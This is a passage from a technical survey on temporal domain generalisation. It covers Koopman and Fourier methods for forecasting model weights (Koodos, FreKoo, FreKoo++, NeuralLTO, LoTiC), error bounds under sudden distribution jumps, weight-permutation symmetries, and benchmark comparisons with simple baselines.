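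Small errors in the real part have large effects over time. If the true value is zero and the learned value is 0.02, the predicted component is 1.35 times its correct size after 15 units of time, twice its correct size after 35 and 5.5 times after 85. A forecast may therefore look accurate throughout a test and fail later.

Cai and colleagues found this pattern on the crescents. The learned $K$ had eigenvalues with both positive and negative real parts. It performed well over the 15 units of the test, but when they extended the forecast to 35 units, the weights left the spiral they had been following.

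Here, a system is called stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. In that case $z$ shrinks towards zero, and the weights the decoder produces settle on fixed values. Stability prevents the forecast from growing without bound, but the resulting model may not fit the data.

For drift known to be periodic, Cai and colleagues restrict the matrix to the form $K = B - B^\top$, where $B$ is learnable. Such a matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that $K^\top = -K$, and it keeps the length of the state constant:

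$$\frac{d}{dt}\|z\|^2 = z^\top (K + K^\top)\,z = 0$$

All its eigenvalues are therefore imaginary or zero, so the state can oscillate but cannot grow or decay. Without the minus sign, the formula would read $BB^\top$, and the same derivative would equal $2\|B^\top z\|^2$. This is never negative, so the state would grow or stay the same size.

With the skew-symmetric form, the path of the weights kept its spiral shape over 85 units. The evidence is plots of this path, without error rates for the long forecasts. The model must still learn the speed of rotation, and if the learned speed is 1% too high, the forecast is 15.3 degrees ahead after 85 units, however stable the path looks. A trend that continues in one direction can be represented only as a section of a very slow cycle.

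The eigenvalue analysis applies directly only to the crescents. On the other five datasets in the main comparison, Koodos replaces the single matrix $K$ with two linear layers and a ReLU between them. The resulting law is nonlinear, so no single set of eigenvalues describes its long-term behaviour.

### FreKoo: extending the strongest cycles

Many real changes recur instead of moving steadily in one direction. In *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods focus on similarity between neighbouring periods and miss these longer cycles. They also point out that fitted weights contain noise, which a forecast can extrapolate as if it were movement. Their method, FreKoo, separates the noise from the movement before extrapolating.

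FreKoo treats each weight as a series of $T$ values and applies a discrete Fourier transform, which expresses the series as a sum of waves. The waves complete 0, 1, 2 or more cycles over the training period, and there are $N = \lfloor T/2 \rfloor + 1$ different frequencies. For each frequency $f$, the method averages the strength of the wave over all $D$ weights:

$$M_f = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_{t,d}\,e^{-2\pi i f t/T}\right|$$

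The rule keeps the $\lceil \tau N \rceil$ strongest frequencies, where the user sets $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Yu, Lu and colleagues call the part of the trajectory it keeps "low-frequency", but the rule selects by strength, not slowness, so it keeps a strong fast cycle and drops a weak slow one. A short history has few frequencies to choose from. The nine training periods of the ten-domain crescents give only five, and with $\tau = 0.9$ the rule keeps them all.

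The Fourier transform only divides the trajectory and does not forecast it. Its waves all repeat after $T$ steps, so extending them would replay the training period from the beginning. For the strong part, FreKoo instead learns an encoder and a Koopman matrix with $z_{t+1} = Kz_t$. A second encoder handles the rest, and a penalty on the differences between successive states, $\sum_t \|z_{t+1}-z_t\|^2$, smooths it. The next weights are

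$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \varphi^{-1}\big(K\,\varphi_{low}(\theta_{t,low}) + \varphi_{high}(\theta_{t,high})\big)$$

FreKoo therefore moves the strong part forward and leaves the rest at its current value. Yu, Lu and colleagues prove that their penalty amounts to assuming that the rest follows a random walk. This fits with leaving it unchanged, since the best forecast of a random walk is its current value.

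Because $K$ now stands for a whole step, the stability condition changes. Each step multiplies a component by an eigenvalue of $K$, so the component and any errors in it die out if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1.

The Fourier split helped most on electricity demand, which has strong seasonal cycles. Removing it raised the error there from 9.2% to 14.2%, and on the crescents from 1.0% to 2.6%. Removing the Koopman operator raised the errors much more, to 28.9% and 15.3%.

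Yu, Lu and colleagues also built a version of the crescents that rotates forwards through ten positions, back to the start, forwards again and back again. They trained on the first 36 domains and tested on the 37th. FreKoo had the lowest error of the four methods they compared, ahead of GI, DRAIN and Koodos. The 37th domain is relatively easy to predict because it completes the second return. The crescents are still moving in the same direction as in the preceding steps, and they end in a position that the training data already contain twice. The experiment shows that FreKoo can learn from a history with reversals, but it does not test whether FreKoo can predict a reversal.

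FreKoo is not a continuous-time method, because both the Fourier transform and the repeated multiplication by $K$ require data equally spaced in time. The best value of $\tau$ depends on the data. High values worked best on the crescents, and intermediate values worked best on household appliance energy use, where more of the movement was noise.

### FreKoo++: a sum of exponentials

In August 2026, Yu and colleagues published FreKoo++, which removes both restrictions. It describes the encoded weights directly as a function of time:

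$$\tilde z(t) = \mathrm{Re}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, e^{\lambda_k t}\right), \qquad \lambda_k = \sigma_k + i\omega_k$$

In this formula, $K$ is the number of terms, $a_k$ is a vector of complex numbers that sets the size and phase of the $k$-th term, and $\mathrm{Re}$ takes the real part. The solutions of the linear law in Koodos have the same form if its matrix is diagonalisable. Koodos learns the matrix and integrates the law numerically, whereas FreKoo++ learns the terms of the solution and can evaluate them at any time in a single calculation.

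This description is very flexible compared with the data available. In the experiments, FreKoo++ uses 32 terms and 32 latent coordinates, so each coordinate has 64 adjustable real coefficients, not counting the eigenvalues, to match 35 observed values on the crescents. Many different sets of eigenvalues can reproduce the same past but lead to different futures. A close fit to the training period is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, and the forecast depends heavily on how the method chooses among the possible paths.

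FreKoo++ makes this choice partly through soft gates, which give each term a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_k = S\big(-\kappa_f(|\omega_k| - f_0)\big)\; S\big(-\kappa_d(-\sigma_k - d_0)\big)$$

$S$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first factor is high for slow oscillations and the second for terms that decay slowly. The method learns the thresholds $f_0$ and $d_0$ from the data, while $\kappa_f$ and $\kappa_d$ control how sharp they are. A forecast for time $t_s$, made after the last observation at $t_T$, then combines two sums:

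$$\hat z(t_s) = \mathrm{Re}\sum_k w_k a_k e^{\lambda_k t_s} + \mathrm{Re}\sum_k (1-w_k)\, a_k e^{\lambda_k t_T}$$

The first sum extrapolates the persistent part to the requested time, and the second freezes the transient part at the last observation. If both factors of a gate equal 0.9, for example, the method extrapolates 81% of that term and freezes the other 19%.

FreKoo++ forecasts from a curve fitted to the whole history, whereas Koodos starts from the weights of the last domain. This makes FreKoo++'s forecast less sensitive to noise in the last domain.

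Training applies this procedure to each pair of neighbouring observations. The method extrapolates the persistent part to the later time, keeps the transient part at its earlier value, and compares the sum with the later domain's encoded weights. The gates learn from forecasts one interval ahead, although at test time the method may have to predict 15 domains ahead. Because the frequency threshold is learnable, a fast but regular cycle can count as persistent if extrapolating it improves these short forecasts.

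The method also penalises positive values of $\sigma_k$ in terms with high weights, because the gates alone would treat a growing term as persistent. A second penalty shrinks the transient terms and pushes the gates to give terms clearly different weights.

#### The error bound

Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the excess risk, the additional expected loss from using the forecast weights instead of the best weights for time $t_s$. In the case where neither the true nor the learned terms grow, it is

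$$\text{excess risk} \le L\Big(\varepsilon_b + B_{dom}\,(t_s-t_T)\,\varepsilon_\lambda + B_{trans} + G\sqrt{R_{spec}}\Big)$$

The constant $L$ limits how much the decoder, the network and the loss can magnify an error in $z$. The total error in the persistent terms at the last observation is $\varepsilon_b$, and the total error in their eigenvalues is $\varepsilon_\lambda$. $B_{dom}$ is the largest size of a true persistent term, and $B_{trans}$ limits the true transient part after $t_T$. The last item covers the part that the method freezes, where $G$ is a constant and $R_{spec}$ is the penalty on transient terms.

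Only the error in the eigenvalues grows with the horizon. It grows linearly, because a slightly wrong frequency or decay rate adds to the forecast error with every unit of time. If terms can grow, the first two items are multiplied by factors $e^{\rho(t_s-t_T)}$, where $\rho$ is a positive growth rate, and the bound rises exponentially, which is the theoretical reason for penalising growth.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

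- The loss, the network and the decoder respond to small changes in a limited way.
- The decoder can produce the best weights for every time.
- The persistent part is a sum of $K$ exponentials whose true eigenvalues stay the same after training.
- The transient part never exceeds $B_{trans}$.

The third assumption requires the future to follow the same law as the past. Every exponential is smooth in time, so the persistent part cannot jump. One could assign a sudden change after training to the transient part, but $B_{trans}$ would have to be as large as the change, and the bound would be of little use.

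#### Does pure oscillation help?

Yu and colleagues also tested a version of FreKoo++ with every $\sigma_k$ set to zero, so that terms could oscillate but not grow or decay. Error rose from 1.3% to 9.7% on the crescents, and the average error in wind speed rose from 16.0 to 17.2 on the cyclone images. They conclude that rates of growth and decay matter as much as frequencies.

This result may be compatible with the one from Koodos, where a similar constraint kept forecasts stable for 85 time units. A constraint could make short forecasts less accurate and still prevent long ones from collapsing. Yu and colleagues measured prediction errors over about 15 units, while Koodos included plots of the weights for its long forecasts but no error rates.

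The constraint also affected the gates in FreKoo++. When every $\sigma_k$ is zero, the second factor of the gate is the same for all terms, so the gates can distinguish terms only by frequency. Part of the increase in error may therefore come from weaker gates rather than from the missing growth and decay. Other changes to the gates also increased the error. Replacing the soft gates with hard cut-offs, for example, raised it to 6.7% on the crescents.

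The standard version of FreKoo++ uses a milder constraint, which permits decay and only discourages growth, and it gave better results. Removing the penalty on growth raised the error from 1.3% to 2.5% and made results vary much more between runs. The fitted weights therefore seem to need some decaying terms, even when the data rotate at constant speed. The experiments do not show which version would be most accurate after 85 units.

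### Drift along more than one dimension

*Continuous Domain Generalization* extends the idea from time to any set of continuous descriptors, such as season and level of economic development. The method, NeuralLTO, assumes that the label rule changes smoothly as the descriptors change. (Yu and colleagues list it as NeuralLio in their comparisons.) For a domain with descriptors $u_i$, it encodes the weights as $e(u_i)$ and moves them to new descriptors $u_j$ by

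$$e(u_j) = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{d}\exp\big((u_j^k-u_i^k)\,V^k(u_i)\big)\right)e(u_i)$$

where $d$ is the number of descriptors. Networks produce one matrix $V^k$ for each of them. The construction comes from the theory of Lie groups, which are families of transformations that vary continuously and can be combined and undone, as rotations can. In Koodos the matrix $K$ is the same everywhere, whereas $V^k$ depends on the starting point, so the direction and speed of change can differ from one region to another.

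Cai, Yao and colleagues want a move from domain A to B and then to C to give the same result as a move directly from A to C. The formula does not guarantee this, because the second move uses matrices from B instead of A, so training has to make the results match. To limit the problem, the method learns moves only between neighbouring domains and starts each prediction from the nearest one.

NeuralLTO assumes smoothness in the descriptors, not in time. Suppose loan defaults depend smoothly on unemployment, and unemployment doubles within a month. NeuralLTO could in principle switch directly to a suitable model if the user supplies the new unemployment rate and the training data include similar values. It cannot do so if the cause of the change is missing from the descriptors.

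The main artificial experiment tests interpolation more than forecasting. Cai, Yao and colleagues varied the size and rotation of the crescents, trained on 50 random combinations and tested on 150 others. NeuralLTO's error was 3.2%, compared with 13.1% for an ordinary network that took the descriptors as extra inputs. The descriptors must also be relevant, because when the researchers added five that contained only noise, error exceeded 30% unless the method used gates to suppress them.

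### Scaling a path to language models

Like DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo are hard to apply to large models. Cai, Song and colleagues applied them to the same small language model, which has 66 million parameters, and the same adapter. The encoders and decoders raised the number of trainable parameters to 466 million for Koodos and 697 million for FreKoo.

LoTiC avoids this growth because only its small matrix $F_t$ changes over time. In its default form the update to the model's weights is

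$$\Delta W(t) = B\,e^{tW}A$$

where $W$ is a learnable matrix, usually 8 by 8. This is again a linear law in continuous time, but it needs no encoder, because the fixed matrices $A$ and $B$ already define the coordinates. On the smallest language model it adds 1,152 parameters to the adapter, and on one with 8 billion parameters it adds 6,144.

The eigenvalues of $W$ have the same meaning as before, except that if all their real parts are negative, the update shrinks to zero and the model returns to its original pretrained weights. Cai, Song and colleagues do not explicitly constrain these eigenvalues, so the update can also grow.

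In the test on the crescents, the 15 training domains and five future ones together span one full turn, so the future orientations never occur in training. Koodos, applied to the adapter, predicted the first future domain well, but then its boundary stopped turning, while LoTiC's continued to rotate through all five.

This approach relied on keeping $A$ and $B$ fixed. On yearbook portraits, versions in which one or both of these larger matrices changed over time had errors between 33.3% and 51.5%, compared with 9.3% for LoTiC. Separately trained adapters, like separately trained networks, can have different weights but behave the same way. The theory behind LoTiC assumes that the best weights for different periods lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Cai, Song and colleagues call this an assumption of coherent evolution, as opposed to "arbitrary changes between domains".

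### A flexible path with a fixed law

These methods relax two restrictions of earlier TDG work. All except FreKoo accept unequal time gaps between domains, and oscillating terms allow change that reverses or returns to an earlier state. They still use a law of motion that stays fixed after training.

| Method | What stays fixed after training | Spacing of observations | Starting point of a forecast |
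|---|---|---|---|
| Koodos | The matrix $K$, or a small network in its place | Any | Weights at the nearest observed time |
| FreKoo | The matrix $K$ for one step | Equal | Weights of the last period, split into two parts |
| FreKoo++ | Eigenvalues, amplitudes and gates | Any | A curve fitted to the whole history |
| NeuralLTO | Networks that produce the matrices $V^k$ | Any | Weights at the nearest descriptors |
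| LoTiC, default form | The matrices $A$, $B$ and $W$ | Any | The shared formula for $\Delta W(t)$ |

The form of the law also determines which reversals a method can represent. In the back-and-forth crescents, the figure passes through the same position once on the way out and once on the way back. The data are the same both times, so the same weights fit, but the figure next moves in the opposite direction. Koodos and FreKoo calculate the next state from the present one, so they can distinguish the two cases only if the weights also record the direction of travel. Large networks can do this because many sets of weights give the same predictions. FreKoo++ does not need to, because its path depends explicitly on time.

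A fixed law can still produce drift that varies. A decaying term slows down, an oscillating one changes direction, and $V^k$ in NeuralLTO varies from place to place. But each method learns these variations from past domains. If the crescents turned at 18 degrees per unit throughout training and at 36 degrees afterwards, a model that had learned the training rotation perfectly would still predict 18 degrees per unit.

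## What a jump does to a forecast

One can calculate how wrong a forecast might be if the data can change only at a limited rate. But no method that uses only past data can guarantee a small error when the data can jump without warning, and extending the recent trend can then produce a larger error than leaving the model unchanged.

### What smoothness guarantees

Let $q(t)$ be the quantity to forecast, such as the angle of the rotating crescents or a single model weight. If $q$ is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

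$$q(t+h) = q(t) + h\,q'(t) + \int_0^h (h-u)\,q''(t+u)\,du$$

The first two terms are the linear forecast, and the integral is its error. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size during the forecast period, the error is at most $M\int_0^h (h-u)\,du = Mh^2/2$.

Suppose the crescents turn at 18 degrees per time unit, and this speed can change by at most 2 degrees per time unit over each unit of time. A linear forecast is then wrong by at most 1 degree after one unit and 25 degrees after five. The latest model, which stays at the present angle, could be wrong by as much as 19 degrees after one unit and 115 degrees after five.

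In practice a forecaster also has to estimate the slope. With two exact observations a time $\Delta$ apart, the bound becomes $Mh(h+\Delta)/2$, which is twice the earlier bound for a forecast one step ahead ($h = \Delta$). If each observation also has an independent error of variance $s^2$, the one-step forecast $2q_t - q_{t-1}$ has an error variance of $5s^2$, compared with $s^2$ when the latest value is used as the forecast. Under a steady trend of $v$ per step, extrapolation has a smaller expected squared error than the latest value only if $v > 2s$.

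The bound is also of little use if $M$ is large. Suppose the crescents turn an extra 90 degrees within a tenth of a time unit and then continue at their old speed. The path can still be twice differentiable, but its second derivative must reach at least $4 \times 90/0.1^2 = 36{,}000$ at some point. The bound on the error over one time unit is then at least 18,000 degrees, or 50 full turns. Because $M$ must also limit the second derivative during the forecast period, past data cannot show that it is small.

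### Two futures with the same past

Without a limit on future change, even unlimited past data are not enough. Imagine two worlds, A and B, with the same past and the same future inputs. Their future labels differ on a fraction $d$ of those inputs. A predictor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. On each input where the labels differ, it can be right in at most one world. Its two error rates therefore satisfy

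$$\text{err}_A + \text{err}_B \ge d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max(\text{err}_A, \text{err}_B) \ge d/2$$

The argument also covers predictors that guess at random, and the amount of training data does not appear in it.

The two moons are an extreme case. Half a turn about the centre of the figure moves each crescent exactly onto the other. In world A the crescents turn by their usual 18 degrees, and in world B they turn by an extra 180 degrees on top of that. The points lie in the same places in both worlds, but every label is reversed. Here $d = 1$, so any predictor is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even if it can see the unlabelled future inputs.

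Knowing the probability of a jump reduces the average error. If world B, where the jump happens, has probability $p$ below one half, predicting the labels of world A gives an expected error of $pd$, the lowest possible. But if the jump happens, the error is still $d$.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) applies the two-worlds argument to data that switch between a calm and a crisis regime. If all training data come from the calm regime, two environments can produce the same training data but different crises. Any learner then has an extra error in at least one environment, proportional to the probability of entering a crisis and to how clearly the two regimes differ. Only data from actual crises reduce this error, not more calm data, and they reduce it slowly because long regimes leave few independent examples.

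Poudel also separates how much regimes differ from when they occur. If a model's error rate is $R_0$ in calm periods and $R_1$ in crises, and the share of crisis data rises from $\pi$ in training to $p$ in the future, the error changes by $(p-\pi)(R_1-R_0)$. For example, if the error rates are 5% and 35% and the share of crisis data rises from 2% to 12%, the overall error rises by three percentage points. On 25 years of global equity data, a penalty based on this mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual loss of performance when Poudel used the true future share of crises. There was no significant correlation when the penalty was estimated from training data alone, which contained information about what crises looked like but not about when the next one would come.

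#### Intervals and averages

Predicting a range instead of a single value does not avoid the problem. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, considers methods that predict an interval for a numerical outcome. For any method whose interval is bounded, there is a possible future with the same past and current input in which the outcome almost certainly falls outside the interval. The guaranteed failure is worse than in the two-worlds argument because the outcome can move to any number, rather than only to one of two labels.

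A method can still control its average miss rate over time, since one failure among 1,000 predictions adds at most 0.1 percentage points. But this requires some room for error from the start. With a 10% target, a method with Fang's guarantee can hardly ever issue a bounded interval in the first nine steps, because a single near-certain miss would push the average above the target. The method must also see the true outcome after each prediction, which TDG does not allow.

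#### When only the inputs jump

Sudden change causes errors even if the label rule stays the same. In *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026) study a learner that sees the true label after each prediction. An adversary may change the input distribution up to $n-1$ times.

Suppose a rule labels a number 1 if it is at or above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1. The adversary first presents 0.5, and the label shows which half contains the threshold. The adversary then moves the inputs to the middle of that half, and it can keep halving the interval this way in each of the $n$ periods. The learner has no basis for predicting each new label, so it is wrong half the time.

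For linear boundaries over $d$ input features, there are $dn+1$ of these questions. Given at least that many predictions, the adversary can force any learner to make about $0.32(dn+1)$ mistakes on average, even if the learner knows when the inputs change. With ten features, each further change adds about three mistakes to this minimum. The learner can limit its mistakes because it receives labels in each new period, whereas a model deployed without labels can repeat the same mistakes until someone retrains it.

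### The cost of one jump

The rotating crescents allow an exact comparison between extrapolation and the latest model. Suppose the figure turns by $v$ degrees at every step, and at one step it turns an extra $J$ degrees in the same direction. The forecaster sees the true angle after each step, and all fitted boundaries are exact. For step $t$, the latest model predicts the previous angle, $\theta_{t-1}$, and linear extrapolation from the last two angles predicts $2\theta_{t-1}-\theta_{t-2}$.

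With $v = 18$ and $J = 90$, five steps around the jump look like this:

| True angle | Latest model predicts | Error | Extrapolation predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0° | 18° | 18° | 0° |
| 36° | 18° | 18° | 36° | 0° |
| 144° | 36° | 108° | 54° | 90° |
| 162° | 144° | 18° | 252° | 90° |
| 180° | 162° | 18° | 180° | 0° |
| **Total** | | **180°** | | **180°** |

Extrapolation is wrong by $J$ twice. It misses the jump, and one step later it overshoots, because it extends the jump as if it were a trend. The latest model is wrong by $v$ at every step, plus $J$ once. Over $n$ steps that include both of extrapolation's errors, the totals are $2J$ for extrapolation and $nv+J$ for the latest model. Extrapolation has the smaller total only if

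$$J < nv$$

Extrapolation and the latest model have the same total error when a 90-degree jump occurs every five steps. When the jumps are ten steps apart, extrapolation has a total error of 180 degrees per ten steps, compared with 270 for the latest model. When they are three steps apart, the latest model is better, with a total error of 144 degrees per three steps, compared with 180 for extrapolation.

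The break-even point depends on the direction of the jump and how error is measured. If the jump goes against the direction of rotation, it partly cancels the latest model's usual lag, and the break-even point rises to seven steps. If errors are squared, it rises to 15, because the two large errors count for more. An angular error also doesn't always cause classification errors. If the gap between the crescents were wide enough for a boundary 18 degrees off to classify every point correctly, the latest model would make mistakes at only one step and extrapolation at two.

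Estimating the slope over a longer window spreads the second error across more forecasts but does not reduce the total absolute error. If the forecaster averages the change over $m$ steps, the jump raises the estimated speed by $J/m$ for the next $m$ forecasts. With a five-step window, the forecast overshoots by 18 degrees five times instead of by 90 degrees once. The total squared error does fall, from $2J^2$ to $J^2 + J^2/m$.

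#### Jumps in level and changes of trend

Extrapolation does better when the speed changes and stays at its new value. If the crescents speed up from 18 to 36 degrees per step, the two-point forecast is wrong by 18 degrees once and then correct, while the latest model is wrong by 36 degrees at every step from then on.

Economists see the same contrast when they forecast with differences. The error of the two-point forecast is the second difference of the series, $\theta_t - 2\theta_{t-1} + \theta_{t-2}$. Hendry (2004) explains in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* that second differencing turns a lasting shift in level into a brief "blip" and a change in trend into a single impulse.

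Hendry compares this simple rule with models that pull each forecast towards a long-run equilibrium estimated from the past. If the equilibrium shifts, an unchanged model keeps pulling towards the old one, even when each new forecast starts from the latest data. In an example with magnitudes based on British money demand, the model's forecast of the next growth rate is off by 0.05 on average, more than three times the standard deviation of ordinary shocks. One period after the shift, repeating the last growth rate gives a forecast that is off by only 0.005 on average, though it is noisier. So after a break, a model fitted to a long history can do worse than a rule that uses only the last two observations.

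The simple rule recovers only because it receives new observations. If the break comes after the forecasts have been made, Hendry notes, both approaches are equally biased. This is the usual situation in TDG, and the errors then depend on whether the jump comes before or after the last training domain:

| Timing of the jump | Latest model's error $h$ steps after training | Extrapolation's error |
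|---|---|---|
| No jump | $hv$ | 0 |
| Between the last two training domains | $hv$ | $hJ$ |
| After training, within the first $h$ steps | $hv + J$ | $J$ |

A jump just before deployment is the worst case for two-point extrapolation. With $J = 90$, the forecast is off by 90 degrees after one step and 180 degrees after two, while the latest model is off by 18 and 36 degrees.

*SynForecast* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on the position of a jump. It compared pairs of monthly series that were identical until one of them shifted by three standard deviations. Three methods then forecast the last 18 months:

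- A method that repeats the values of the previous year was affected only if the shift fell within its last season of data.
- An exponential smoothing method fitted to the whole history paid a small cost for any shift six or more months back.
- A neural network that sees only 18 months of data was strongly affected by shifts within those months and hardly at all by earlier ones.

These are time-series methods, but the same trade-off applies to TDG. A method with a short memory stops being affected by an old jump, but a recent jump makes up a larger part of what it learns from.

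### How different forecasters handle a jump

The two-point rule at least adapts to new data. The methods in the previous sections learn a more complex path, and how they fail depends on the form of that path.

#### Differential equations

A differential equation specifies the speed of a path. If the speed never exceeds $R$, the path can move at most $Rh$ in a time $h$. In Koodos the state follows $dz/dt = Kz$, so a larger matrix $K$ allows faster movement, but $K$ is the same at all times. If $K$ rotates the state by 18 degrees per time unit, the state turns 1.8 degrees in a tenth of a unit. To turn 90 degrees in that time, the state would have to rotate 50 times as fast, and it would then also rotate that fast before and after the jump.

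A jump within the training data can also distort the law. Cai and colleagues train Koodos on every pair of an earlier and a later domain. If 35 training domains contain one jump after the 17th, only one of the 34 steps between neighbours crosses it, but $17 \times 18 = 306$ of the 595 pairs do. More than half of the pairs therefore include a displacement that does not depend on the time between the two domains, and a steady rotation cannot fit both these and the remaining pairs. The encoder may reduce the conflict by using different coordinates for the two regimes, but the law still cannot predict when the next switch will come.

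#### Sums of exponentials

FreKoo++, the method of Yu and colleagues, represents the encoded weights as a finite sum of exponentials. Any interval of such a path, however short, determines the whole path. If two of these sums agree on an interval, their difference is also a finite sum of exponentials and is zero on that interval. A finite sum of exponentials has a convergent power series around every point, so if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere.

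A steadily rotating path and a path that jumps tomorrow can be identical until today. A sum of exponentials that matches their shared past exactly can only continue along the steady path.

A rapidly growing term can match the start of a jump, but not the levelling off that follows. At an exponential growth rate of 10 per time unit, a term of size 0.001 at the last observation reaches 22 after one unit and about 485,000 after two. The path would level off only if other terms cancelled this growth almost exactly.

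#### Fourier series

FreKoo, the predecessor of FreKoo++, splits the path of the model's weights over time into waves of different frequencies and extrapolates the strongest ones. A sudden step contains waves of all frequencies, so a method that keeps only some of them turns the step into a gradual ramp with ripples on both sides.

Suppose a weight is 0 for the first 20 periods and 90 for the next 20. The average plus the strongest wave overshoots the upper level by about 12. Adding the next strongest reduces the overshoot to 9, but the curve still takes ten periods to climb from its lowest point to its highest. More waves make the ramp steeper and the ripples narrower, but the overshoot settles at about 9% of the step, or 8 in this example. This is the Gibbs phenomenon. Reducing the higher-frequency waves gradually instead of cutting them off shrinks the overshoot but makes the ramp wider.

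The remaining waves stay at their last value. The part that FreKoo extrapolates causes the problem, because it starts to move before the jump and continues afterwards. FreKoo therefore fits the Koopman matrix to transitions that never occurred in the data.

A smooth trend can produce the same effect. The waves repeat after the last period, so a weight that rises steadily appears to drop back to its starting value there. The resulting ripples are strongest at the two ends of the record, and the forecast starts from the later end.

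#### Averages of past models

Averaging limits how far a forecast can stray, but it cannot produce a model for a regime unlike any in the past. Liu and colleagues say that TEA, their averaging method, cannot guarantee good performance under abrupt shifts. They argue that the task then becomes ordinary domain generalisation, and that TEA still brings gains there. Their experiment with shuffled training periods only partly supports this argument, because shuffling breaks the order of the past domains but does not test a jump in the future domain, which stays the same.

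### Smooth data can produce jagged weights

So far the weights have followed the data, but in neural networks they can jump even when the data change smoothly.

One cause is competition between minima of the loss. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss

$$L(w,t) = (w^2-1)^2 + tw$$

Around $t=0$, the loss has two minima, one near $w=1$ and one near $w=-1$. The first is lower before $t=0$ and the second is lower afterwards. The best weight therefore jumps from near 1 to near −1 at $t=0$, even though the loss changes smoothly with time.

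Another cause is the order of a network's hidden units. A layer with $m$ units has $m!$ equivalent orderings, or 40,320 for eight units. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) shows that training is equally likely to produce any of them if the initial weights have no preferred order and the training procedure treats all units alike. Networks retrained from new random weights in each period will therefore almost never have matching units in the same positions.

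A small example shows what this does to a forecast. Let $r(x)$ be $x$ for positive inputs and zero otherwise. The networks

$$f_1(x) = r(x) - r(-x), \qquad f_2(x) = -r(-x) + r(x)$$

both compute $f(x) = x$. The weights into and out of the two units are $(1,-1)$ in the first network and $(-1,1)$ in the second. Averaging the weights gives a network that always returns zero. Adding the last change gives the weights $(-3,3)$ on both sides and the output $9x$. There was no drift at all, but both methods of combining the models failed.

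Madaan and colleagues compared linear regression with a neural network on artificial data in which the true coefficients of a linear relationship followed a cubic curve over time. The regression weights converged to these coefficients, and extending the path of the weights gave accurate forecasts. The neural network fitted each period equally well, but its weights had no unique path, and forecasts based on them were much worse.

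#### Fine-tuning in sequence

Sequential training, which starts each period from the previous period's weights, avoids new random orderings and usually keeps the model near the same minimum. Madaan and colleagues projected the weights onto a few dimensions and found smooth paths with sequential training and scattered ones without it. They conclude that sequential training is necessary for extrapolating weights, but not sufficient.

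The two-minimum example shows one reason. A model that follows the minimum near $w=1$ stays there after $t=0$, although the other minimum is now better. At $t \approx 1.54$ the minimum it follows disappears and the weight jumps from 0.58 to −1.15, so sequential training has delayed the jump but not prevented it.

Sequential training can also add to the movement of the weights. Madaan and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights grew from period to period under sequential training but stayed flat when each model was trained from scratch. A method that extrapolates the path of the weights also extends this growth, which comes at least partly from the training procedure.

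The opposite problem occurs if the data jump but training is too short to catch up. Suppose a model closes half the distance to the best weights in each period. If the best weights jump by 90, the model is 45 away at the end of the first period, 22.5 after the second and 11.25 after the third. The model's weights appear to drift gradually, so a smooth path of weights is not good evidence that the data changed smoothly.

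#### Aligning the units

Another remedy is to reorder the hidden units after training. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this in networks with up to 1,024 hidden units. The procedure represents each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights and averages the networks from several training runs on the same period. It then reorders each network's units to bring them as close as possible to the average, recalculates the average and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best ordering at each stage without trying them all.

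In the example with two units, alignment would swap them back, and both the average and the extrapolated network would correctly compute $f(x)=x$. But reordering units cannot align networks that have settled in genuinely different minima. It also does not remove other symmetries, such as doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it. And if two units gradually become similar and then diverge again, the best matching of units between periods may change suddenly.

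GI, DRAIN, Koodos and LoTiC have no separately trained models to align. When a method fits the weights for all periods together, training can find, among many equivalent sets of weights, those that lie on a simple path. But training also favours a simple path when the data jump, so the fitted path may pass gradually from the old regime to the new one, through weights that suit neither.

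## How forecasting methods score against simple baselines

Papers that introduce forecasting methods usually report lower errors than both simple baselines (the latest model and the pooled model). A separate comparison on larger models found no method that consistently beat the latest model. The two findings are compatible because the studies tested different methods on different data and gave the methods different information.

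### Results on the standard benchmarks

Yu and colleagues compare FreKoo++ with 12 other methods on six datasets with irregular observation times. Every method trains on roughly the first 70% of the domains and predicts the rest without further updates. In the selected results below, the first three columns show error rates in percent and the last two show average absolute errors. The column for flu risk, which the models estimate from tweets, shows the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A higher AUC is better, and 0.5 is chance.

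| Method | Crescents | Rotated digits | Yearbook | Flu risk (AUC) | Cyclones | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 13.5 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 0.54 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| Latest model, trained on the last domain only | 55.7 | 74.2 | 11.3 | 0.54 | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Latest model, fine-tuned through all domains | 51.9 | 57.1 | 11.0 | 0.52 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| CIDA | 18.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 0.63 | 17.0 | 10.2 |
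| DRAIN | 53.2 | 59.1 | 10.5 | 0.57 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| Koodos | 2.8 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.71 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
| NeuralLTO | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.68 | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| FreKoo++ | 1.3 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.72 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

On the crescents, FreKoo++ makes about a tenth as many errors as the pooled model. The relative gains on real data are smaller. Compared with the best of the three baselines, FreKoo++ lowers the error by 14% on cyclone wind speeds, 37% on Yearbook (classifying school portraits by gender), and 56% on house prices. Most of the gain on house prices doesn't require forecasting the network's weights. CIDA, an adaptation method that conditions the network on time instead, lowers the error from 19.9 to 10.2.

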